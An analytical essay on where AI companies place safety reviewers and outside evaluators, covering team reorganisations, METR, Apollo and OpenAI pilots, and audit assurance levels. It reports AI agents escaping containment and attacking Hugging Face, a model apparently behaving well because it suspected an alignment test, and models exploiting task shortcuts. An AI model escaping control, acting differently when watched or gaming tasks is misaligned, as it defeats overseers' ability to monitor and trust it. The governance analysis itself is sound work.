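A professional home outside the project also protects the Munich ethicists. Most of them belong to university institutes for ethics or the social study of science, and they publish for their own fields as well as with the engineers. The army clinicians who worked with commanders but spent their days among colleagues had similar protection, which a lone ethicist at a start-up would lack.

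Willem and colleagues describe examples of better inputs, clearer warnings and new plans, but none of a team that gave up its product. Perhaps the projects were all worth finishing, though the methods may also have made teams more likely to improve a product than to abandon it. In a workshop on robots for older people, engineers and nursing professionals had to build a care robot together out of Lego. This task would have made it hard for a nurse to argue that the money should go on more nurses instead. The participants then agreed on a framework for responsible research that included compassion and autonomy.

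The same project ran discussion groups with nursing students, who raised concerns about the robots and suggested uses that the engineers hadn't considered. People who will work with a product, but whose careers don't depend on it, may be better placed than the embedded ethicist to say that it isn't needed.

### Ethics staff in technology companies

Munich's projects were research consortia, where an ethicist is unlikely to lose her university post for disagreeing with the engineers. Company staff are at greater risk of losing their jobs. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), an interview study of people who work on AI ethics in technology companies, found that companies' policies often had little connection with what they did. Companies gave priority to products and their performance metrics, and leaders gave ethics too little support.

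Without formal authority, ethics staff had to rely on personal influence and charisma. The researchers call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to promote their cause around the company largely alone. This often put them at high personal risk, which the researchers think may be especially high for people from marginalised backgrounds. McLennan and colleagues cite Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher whose departure from Google they see as an example of an extreme power imbalance.

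Bank risk managers often have to earn their influence too, but supervisors expect banks to give the chief risk officer access to the board and some protection from dismissal. The ethics staff had no comparable support. Influence that depends on personal relationships is also easy to lose when a company closes or moves an ethics team, as some AI companies have done.

The ethics staff in these interviews could see problems but lacked the power to get them fixed, which is a different failure from absorption. Rotating them to another team would therefore do little good. They would need a formal right to be heard and some job protection. Absorption may still be common in companies, since interviews are unlikely to reveal it among ethicists, just as they are among bank risk staff. Product managers might also describe the same disputes differently, for example as ethics staff asking for impractical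 changes.

### Projects with and without an ethicist

Most accounts of this work come from the people who do it. The Munich researchers describe their own projects, and Fisher led STIR and co-wrote the 2026 study. They know details that an outsider would miss, but they also have an interest in showing that the method works.

Comparisons with projects that had no visitor are even rarer. Both laboratories in each STIR pair had a visitor, so the pairs can show how a visitor's effect varies between places but not what would have happened without one. *Mapping the Integrative field*, a survey of similar methods, sets out a way to compare them with one another. Colorado School of Mines states in a notice about an energy research project that, with few exceptions, nobody has systematically assessed how well such methods work.

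A funder could fill much of this gap by offering an embedded ethicist to a random third of the medical AI projects it approves. Another third could get a weekly video call with the same ethicists, and the rest could carry on as usual. The video-call group would help show whether any benefit came from embedding the ethicist or just from having one. Reviewers who didn't know which group each project was in could then compare the original plans with the finished products, and test the products for harms such as worse results for older women. They should also count the projects that teams abandoned, and ask why.

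## Where AI companies have put their safety reviewers

A safety reviewer in an AI company judges whether a model or research project is safe enough to proceed. Unlike an embedded ethicist, who can offer several options and leave the choice to the engineers, a safety reviewer sometimes has to tell colleagues that a training run should stop, or that a finished model should not be released while competitors release theirs.

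### From a test to a decision

Safety review consists of designing tests for dangerous capabilities, running them on a new model, writing up the risk and deciding what to do about it. Different people may do each job, and the people who know most about a model rarely make that decision.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European rules, sorts models into tiers. A model in the second tier for cyberattacks could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A third-tier model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Testers start with automated evaluations. A low score can help rule out a capability, but a high score does not prove the model has it, so testers may add attacks by human experts or expensive outside tests. The final classification is a judgement based on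 all the evidence.

A low score can also mislead. A model may fail a hacking test because the testers gave it poor tools, so OpenAI treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a capability as a lower bound on what the model can do. A tester who works near the researchers is more likely to know which tools help. A distant reviewer could therefore underestimate a danger even if nobody puts pressure on her, although people usually expect distance to make reviewers stricter.

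In a statement for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said that its preparedness team forecast and measured dangerous capabilities, its research teams worked on making models safe and reliable, and its platform safety teams watched how people used released models. A Safety Advisory Group then assessed the risks and safeguards. According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, both the preparedness team and the advisory group date from the company's first framework in December 2023.

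OpenAI's advisory group consists of company leaders from different functions. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group can recommend approving a release, testing further or strengthening the protections. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group therefore has no veto, but it could still have a good deal of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, because executives who have no time to study the tests may accept its advice.

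### Why reviewers are hard to keep at a distance

An unreleased model exists only on the company's own systems, so a reviewer needs access to them. Testing methods also change fast, and a test that challenged last year's model may be too easy for this year's. The few people who understand both the systems and the methods have often trained models themselves, sometimes in the team they now review.

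In October 2024, Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, the executive responsible for its policy on dangerous capabilities. Few people could have understood the tests for those capabilities better, but he also had a large stake in the research. The Basel Committee doesn't want bank risk managers to oversee activities they used to run, but an AI company that applied this rule strictly would have very few candidates.

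Short deadlines make embedding reviewers even more attractive. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". A reviewer with a week instead of several months has to rely on what she already knows about the model, which favours someone embedded in the team. She also has less time to check what her colleagues tell her.

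### Arrangements at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI now reviews models earlier than it used to. Its governance framework covers released models, and covers internal use only where a model might get around human oversight. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that a company should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, these documents would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration.

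OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November a model needed one safety review to move from research to employee use and another before public release. The company acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases. Its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but it is unclear which ones must be. If people close to the model handle most reviews, the system is closer to embedding than the existence of a central group implies.

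Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, since revised, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the final decision after reading a report on the model's capabilities. In 2025 the company published a pilot report, written by its alignment researchers, who study how to make models act as people intend, on the risk that one of its models might sabotage its work. A separate internal team that looks for flaws in such arguments reviewed the report, as did METR, an outside evaluator. Like the second partner on a company audit, the internal reviewers had the same employer as the writers but hadn't made the argument themselves.

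Google has separated the testers more explicitly. Its 2024 technical report on the Gemini 1.5 models describes development evaluations, which the model's own team ran, and assurance evaluations, which a group outside the team ran at major milestones. The outside group kept its test questions from the developers and gave them only general findings. This guards against developers training a model to pass the exact questions without making it any safer, a danger that bank risk staff seldom face. But it also gives developers less information about what to fix.

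Meta's best-documented recent change concerns its apps, not tests of frontier models. In May 2025, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews of product changes. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human reviewers for new or complicated ones. But the product team's answers would help determine whether a human reviewed the change, so a team that didn't see a risk, or didn't want to, could keep the change away from the people most likely to notice the risk.

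Written frameworks are only a partial guide to these arrangements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, some of them on risk governance. Readers can use such a comparison to identify companies that have promised little, but not to determine whether the others do what they promised.

### Reorganisations from 2022 to 2026

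Several large companies have moved or broken up teams that worked on AI ethics or safety.

| When | Team | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Microsoft's Ethics and Society team | Most moved elsewhere in the company, and Microsoft then laid off the rest |
| November 2023 | Meta's Responsible AI team | Most moved to the generative AI product group |
| April 2024 | Google's responsible AI teams | Some moved to Google DeepMind, others to a central trust and safety team |
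| May 2024 | OpenAI's Superalignment team | The leaders resigned and others joined other research teams |
| October 2024 | OpenAI's AGI Readiness team | The head resigned and others joined other teams |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's Mission Alignment team | The head took a new post and others joined other teams |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's safety teams | They came under an executive who also leads research |
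| July 2026 | OpenAI's preparedness team | Separate leads took over each type of risk, though OpenAI denies disbanding the team |

These teams did different jobs, so not every row counts as a loss of reviewers. The Superalignment team mainly researched how to control future models. According to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*, in December 2023 a different department, Safety Systems, handled the misuse of existing models. The AGI Readiness team advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for much more capable AI.

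Companies have often defended these moves as a way to bring safety staff closer to the product. In March 2023, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in Platformer that a Microsoft executive had told the company's ethics team in a recorded meeting that more of its work would move into product teams. He also described pressure from senior leadership to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. Microsoft kept a central Office of Responsible AI, which wrote its rules. Former members of the ethics team said that designers often couldn't see how those rules applied to their products, and that the team's job had been to show them. When Microsoft laid off the team's last members, it lost people who connected the central office with the designers.

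Meta said its staff would keep supporting responsible AI across the company after the move. According to press reports at the time, the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before anyone acted on its proposals. If so, Meta may have broken up a separate team that was already too weak to achieve much. Sitting with the product group could have made the team's members more useful, but would also have made them easier to overrule.

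In January 2024, Wired reported that Google was restructuring the small team that checked projects against its AI principles and that the team's leader had left. Google said the work would continue in a stronger form, though some employees doubted it. In April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said he wanted responsible AI researchers closer to where the company built its models. The reorganisation that month was only partly a case of embedding, because it moved some staff towards the developers and others into a central department.

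OpenAI said in May 2024 that it was integrating the Superalignment team's work more deeply into its research. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Miles Brundage, head of AGI Readiness, left that October, saying he wanted to be more independent and publish more freely. When the Mission Alignment team ended in 2026, OpenAI described the change as routine for a fast-moving company. That team's former head, Joshua Achiam, left the company in July. He said he could work on AI safety outside a frontier laboratory, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va* (2026).

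### The merger of safety and research at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. Heidecke, by then head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety harder to coordinate. Chen said publicly that the merger would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

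This is the usual argument for embedding, and it is reasonable, because a reviewer who sees a finished model a week before launch can change very little. But the merger brought the two groups together by changing who the safety staff report to. OpenAI could have placed reviewers in research teams and kept a head of safety who answered directly to the chief executive. The merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

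The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this, telling Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that the leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. It had not previously named the executive responsible. In the original article, Constantin objected that no single team now saw all the risks together. Jain can if she has the time and staff to combine the leads' findings, but all three could still miss a dangerous combination of modest capabilities.

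### Who knew about the July 2026 attack

In the same month, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and "ignored or missed" signs in earlier weeks that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents in testing more than 80 times.

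No court has tested these allegations. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. The company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations.

The right fix depends on whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them. If reviewers saw that agents had escaped but didn't report it, or reported it and were overruled, they needed more independence or authority. If nobody looked at the records, OpenAI needed better monitoring or more people to read the results, because a more independent head of safety would still have learned of the attack from Hugging Face, just as late.

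The merger is an unlikely cause. Wired reported it on 10 July, and OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, so the alleged signs came mostly or entirely before the merger, when OpenAI still had a preparedness team. The attack is therefore weak evidence against embedding, and it offers little support for the view that the earlier structure was adequate.

Many of OpenAI's stated remedies are technical. It has cut off internet access for the systems that train its frontier models, and it now monitors all internal use of models with access to tools. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), it also promised to spend significantly more on intervening quickly when models misbehave. But somebody still has to decide what an alert means. OpenAI's incident plan calls for a retrospective review only "if needed", so a team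 could close a small incident without anyone comparing it with similar ones elsewhere. Wells Fargo's legal and personnel departments similarly dealt with fake accounts case by case and overlooked the pattern.

### Resignations, dismissals and candour

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI model launches, published his reasons for resigning in October 2026. He wrote that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought necessary as it rushed from one launch to the next, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

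Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and helped to write its preparedness framework, so long contact had evidently not made him accept the company's view. But when critics resign, those who stay may be the ones who agree with the company. A safety team can therefore grow steadily more comfortable with the company's risks even if none of its members change their minds.

He blamed the company's culture rather than the position of its safety staff. One of his remedies was for AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. These experts would bring standards from outside the industry and have fewer friends in the research teams, but they would need time to learn how models behave and might depend on the researchers to teach them.

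OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers for what it called improper handling of sensitive information. Kommersant reports that the company accused them of passing confidential information to an AI safety organisation. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports that Achiam didn't think safety researchers should be free to reveal technical secrets, but argued that the kind of information involved mattered. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what kind it was. The dismissals may have been justified, but a reviewer who can't tell what they're allowed to share may avoid discussing a worrying result even with people entitled to hear it.

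### Schuett's proposals and the European rules

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, has proposed that AI companies adopt the three lines of defense that banks use. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), he puts research and product teams in the first line, where banks have their trading desks. He argues that the model would expose risks that every team assumes another is handling and help the board oversee management.

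His *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* concentrates on the third line. Internal auditors would report to the board instead of senior management. They would examine the company's methods for controlling risk rather than decide whether a particular model is safe. Before the July attack, for example, an auditor might have asked who read the alerts from OpenAI's test environment, then checked a sample to see whether anyone had. This takes less specialist knowledge than judging a model's hacking ability, which helps when qualified reviewers are scarce. Auditors could also receive complaints from whistleblowers.

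Schuett accepts that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its quality depends on its auditors. Even with all three lines of defense, UBS lost billions. Its internal auditors had warned about the kind of securities that caused the losses, but the resulting review finished too late.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses a similar division. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the code's safety and security chapter agree to assign four responsibilities for the most serious risks.

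| Responsibility | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or other independent body |
| Ownership | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as research |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run those activities |
| Assurance | Someone who can report independently to the board, such as a head of internal audit |

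The code also calls for enough staff and money, and for a culture in which employees can question decisions without retaliation. It doesn't specify whether reviewers should sit with researchers, so a company could embed all its reviewers in research teams and still comply, as long as the executive who monitors the risk isn't also in charge of research.

OpenAI's merger comes close to that limit, since Glaese's title covers both research and safety. OpenAI would need to give the monitoring duty to somebody else, and it may have done so. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that an Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with EU rules. It also says that the head of safety systems, the information security chief and the general counsel can propose changes to the framework. But the head of safety systems reports to Glaese. The general counsel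 is further from research, but would depend on the safety staff for almost all information about a model.

### Three designs compared

An AI company could place reviewers in its research teams, put them in a central group, or assign them to particular teams but base them with other reviewers. The third design resembles the army clinics whose clinicians worked with particular units but spent their days with other clinicians. The table is based on the assumption that reviewers have the same pay and powers in all three designs.

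| | Reviewers in research teams | Central group | Assigned reviewers with a central base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | They hear about odd results and changes of plan early, but know little about other teams | They can compare models, but depend on what teams send them | They hear most news early and can compare it with colleagues |
| Candour | Researchers talk freely, but reviewers may hesitate to object | Reviewers object more easily, but researchers may send guarded reports | Researchers have to trust someone who reports elsewhere |
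| Speed | Quick decisions on small changes | Queues form when several models are ready at once | Quick when the assigned reviewer is free |
| Staffing | Every team needs its own reviewers | The company can move people to the most urgent model | Each team needs a second reviewer who knows it |

Suppose an agent in a training run contacts an outside server. A researcher sees it, thinks it is a harmless software fault and fixes it. An embedded reviewer would probably hear about it over lunch, but might accept the explanation. A central reviewer would be more sceptical if she knew, but the researcher has no reason to report a fault he has already fixed. An assigned reviewer might hear about it a day or two later and mention it to colleagues. If one of them has seen the same fault in another team, the reviewers have a reason to investigate.

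An assigned reviewer therefore looks like the best choice for frontier research, though nobody seems to have compared the three designs inside an AI company. Her advantage depends on having a central base where she can safely disagree with the researchers. If the head of research also runs that base, her colleagues there may encourage her to object, but their shared boss may still overrule them all. Waiting a day or two can also be too long once agents act on their own. Monitoring software or the researchers then have to be able to stop a run immediately, and the reviewer decides whether it may restart.

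The shortage of qualified people limits the third design more than the other two. With 12 reviewers and six research teams, a company could place two reviewers in each team, but a resignation would leave one person to cover a launch. A central group could put all 12 on one model, though most of them would hardly know it. Under the third design, each reviewer could have one main team and act as backup for another, so each team would have four reviewers who knew it. If keeping up with a team takes a day a week, the backup role would take each reviewer a second day, or a fifth of her working time.

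A company that can't spare those days can bring in outsiders. OpenAI agreed to do this with four organisations in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

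## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company and sees non-public information, but her employer is another organisation. Unlike the company's own safety reviewers, she doesn't depend on it for a promotion. She can also see how the company trained a model and talk to the people who did the work, which an assessor testing the model remotely can't do.

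Suppose again that an agent in a training run contacts an outside server, and a researcher fixes the fault without reporting it. A remote tester, who receives only the finished model, would probably never learn of the incident. An embedded evaluator might learn of it by reading the records or talking to the researcher, if the company lets her do either.

Some outside reviewers have worked between these two positions. The non-profit METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees to review Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report. A reviewer with this kind of access can ask good questions but has to know what to ask about. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and called for formal commitments on access.

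### What a test score leaves out

Inside information can change what a test result means. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research, another outside evaluator. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reasons to think that a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring, but Apollo could also read its reasoning. In 52% of these samples, Apollo found clear signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison samples. The model may therefore have behaved well partly because it suspected it was being tested.

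OpenAI's other example is METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time a person would need. The estimate fell from about 13 hours to about six after reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut. Because this judgement can halve the estimate, there is good reason for someone other than the developer to make it.

OpenAI wants outside evaluators to report the claim they tested, the model's tools and budget, and their checks for distorted results, where security and confidentiality allow. This is sensible advice for running a valid test, but it doesn't cover who chooses the evaluator, who pays, or whether the developer can withhold the report.

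Even a valid test may not predict how a model will behave in other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative outside the settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). An embedded evaluator can partly address this problem by examining how a model behaves in the company's everyday work.

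### METR's pilot with four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving.

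METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR did not need the companies' approval for the public report that followed. It sent them a draft a week before publication, made minor edits for accuracy and added some information. Some earlier agreements had required approval for the whole report, so this arrangement gave METR more independence.

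Before approving information for the report, any company could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR was unusually frank that it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies. This dependence affected the pilot's design and how hard METR resisted redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stands by its findings, but readers know about these compromises only because METR disclosed them.

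A separate arrangement came closer to embedding. At the suggestion of an Anthropic employee, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company examining part of its internal monitoring and security systems. METR published an account on 26 March. Further findings appeared in the report on the four companies, in which Anthropic could redact its non-public information. In October, METR published an account of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by a METR employee and one from Redwood Research.

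An evaluator who spends three weeks inside a company has little time to become attached to it, although one New York Fed supervisor thought three weeks was long enough for that to happen. The evaluator also has little time to look beyond the system under review.

### Amodei's commitment and Altman's pledge

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for competitors.

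Dario Amodei's argument starts from the limits of self-reporting. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but he says "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An embedded evaluator could look for what the company left out.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the same day. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and wrote "we will do the same", according to The Guardian's *We must slow the pace*. Later that month six companies signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, which a company could do without having the evaluator work inside it. NPR describes the accord's steps as voluntary.

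Amodei compared his proposal to the supervisors who work inside banks. Both arrangements give outsiders daily access, but an AI company can send home evaluators it invited in, while a bank can't do that with government examiners. He wants governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies, and in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included them among five proposed principles for legislation.

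### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an outside evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet because of the joint group.

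Under an arrangement that began in October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

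Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This matters as much as the laptops, because an evaluator who can read every document may still miss what people say in informal conversation.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in the lowest tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights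 afterwards. This gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic during the first review, though it may also be ordinary caution with a new partner.

METR published reviews of two other sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. It had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, so the fact that it published these reviews is weak evidence that the new access has made a difference.

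### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi quotes the companies' descriptions of the work.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits on time, scope or publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, then two public reports |
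| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run at first, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

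Assessors can receive unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on the study. METR can also set its own priorities within the chosen run. These are serious investigations, and OpenAI had no legal obligation to allow them.

The pilots still fall well short of what Altman promised. Zvi points out that they are brief, that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that OpenAI limits whom the assessors can talk to. None of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still keep Altman's promise.

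The two companies' arrangements also have different risks. An assessor who needs two weeks to learn her way around loses a third of a six-week study. In an ongoing posting of the kind Amodei proposed, the usual danger is that assessors gradually adopt the company's point of view. Anthropic's evaluators could limit that danger by rotating their staff, with some overlap between postings.

### Assurance levels and independence

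An evaluator's location is a poor guide to how much confidence her conclusions deserve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

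Brundage and colleagues equate AAL-1 with the best current practice. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the whole organisation. At AAL-4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

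METR's position at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2, because METR has broad access and a remit that covers the company's practices. OpenAI's studies are harder to grade, because an assessor with all the relevant records of one training run may still know almost nothing about the decision to release the model.

Brundage and colleagues take independence to mean freedom from commercial and political influence. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they propose standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who know the work well but whose organisations would benefit from more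 auditing.

### Depending on the host

Outside evaluators can depend on AI companies for access as well as money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it is well placed to refuse an AI company's fees. But it can't study an unreleased model unless the company gives it access, and its report on the four companies described how the need for good relations affected its judgement calls. Outside funding would help an evaluator that fears losing a contract much more than one that fears losing access. For the latter, a legal right of entry is the more obvious remedy.

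The prospect of a job or a takeover can also compromise an evaluator. According to Zvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit. But an evaluator whose host company might buy it risks losing the sale, as well as its fee, if it writes an unwelcome report.

Cooling-off periods would reduce this problem but make specialists scarcer. In a hypothetical case where 60 people could do the work and 12 moved between evaluators and AI companies each year, a one-year wait would leave a fifth of them idle at any time.

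The field already relies heavily on METR. It has staff inside Anthropic, has agreed to assess OpenAI's largest training run, and has investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In October it was also investigating incidents at Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide. METR can recognise when one company is unusually careless, much as a bank examiner can after seeing several banks. But if METR's methods have a blind spot, it will affect several companies, and a dispute with one company could make others nervous about letting METR in.

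Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He contrasted the team with the examiner teams in large American banks. Some countries supervise big banks with similarly small teams, though, so six people could do useful work if they choose their questions well. They can't check everything, so their silence on a subject doesn't mean they approve.

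### Secrets, redactions and conversations

Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they worried about trade secrets, Reuters reported. The worry is reasonable, since details of a model's architecture could help a competitor and an account of an unfixed security flaw could help an attacker. Every outside organisation that holds sensitive files also gives attackers another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

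The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A training method might be valuable to competitors because it works well, and worrying to everyone else because it rewards a model for hiding what it does. Redacting the method would protect the secret but also remove the warning, and readers couldn't tell whether the company had a good reason for the redaction.

Companies can protect their secrets without being the only ones to decide what stays secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The auditors could then publish a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator who had read both versions could say whether the redactions were fair. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews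 with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and any limits on access.

OpenAI's rules limit what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what it learns from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

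This rule guards against publishing gossip, and Apollo can still use a conversation as a lead. But the rule also makes soft information hard to report. If three researchers privately tell Apollo that managers discourage them from raising alarms, there may be no document to prove it, and OpenAI has little reason to confirm it.

Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Either way, the company could reassure its staff by giving them advance written permission to talk to embedded evaluators, with a short list of excluded subjects.
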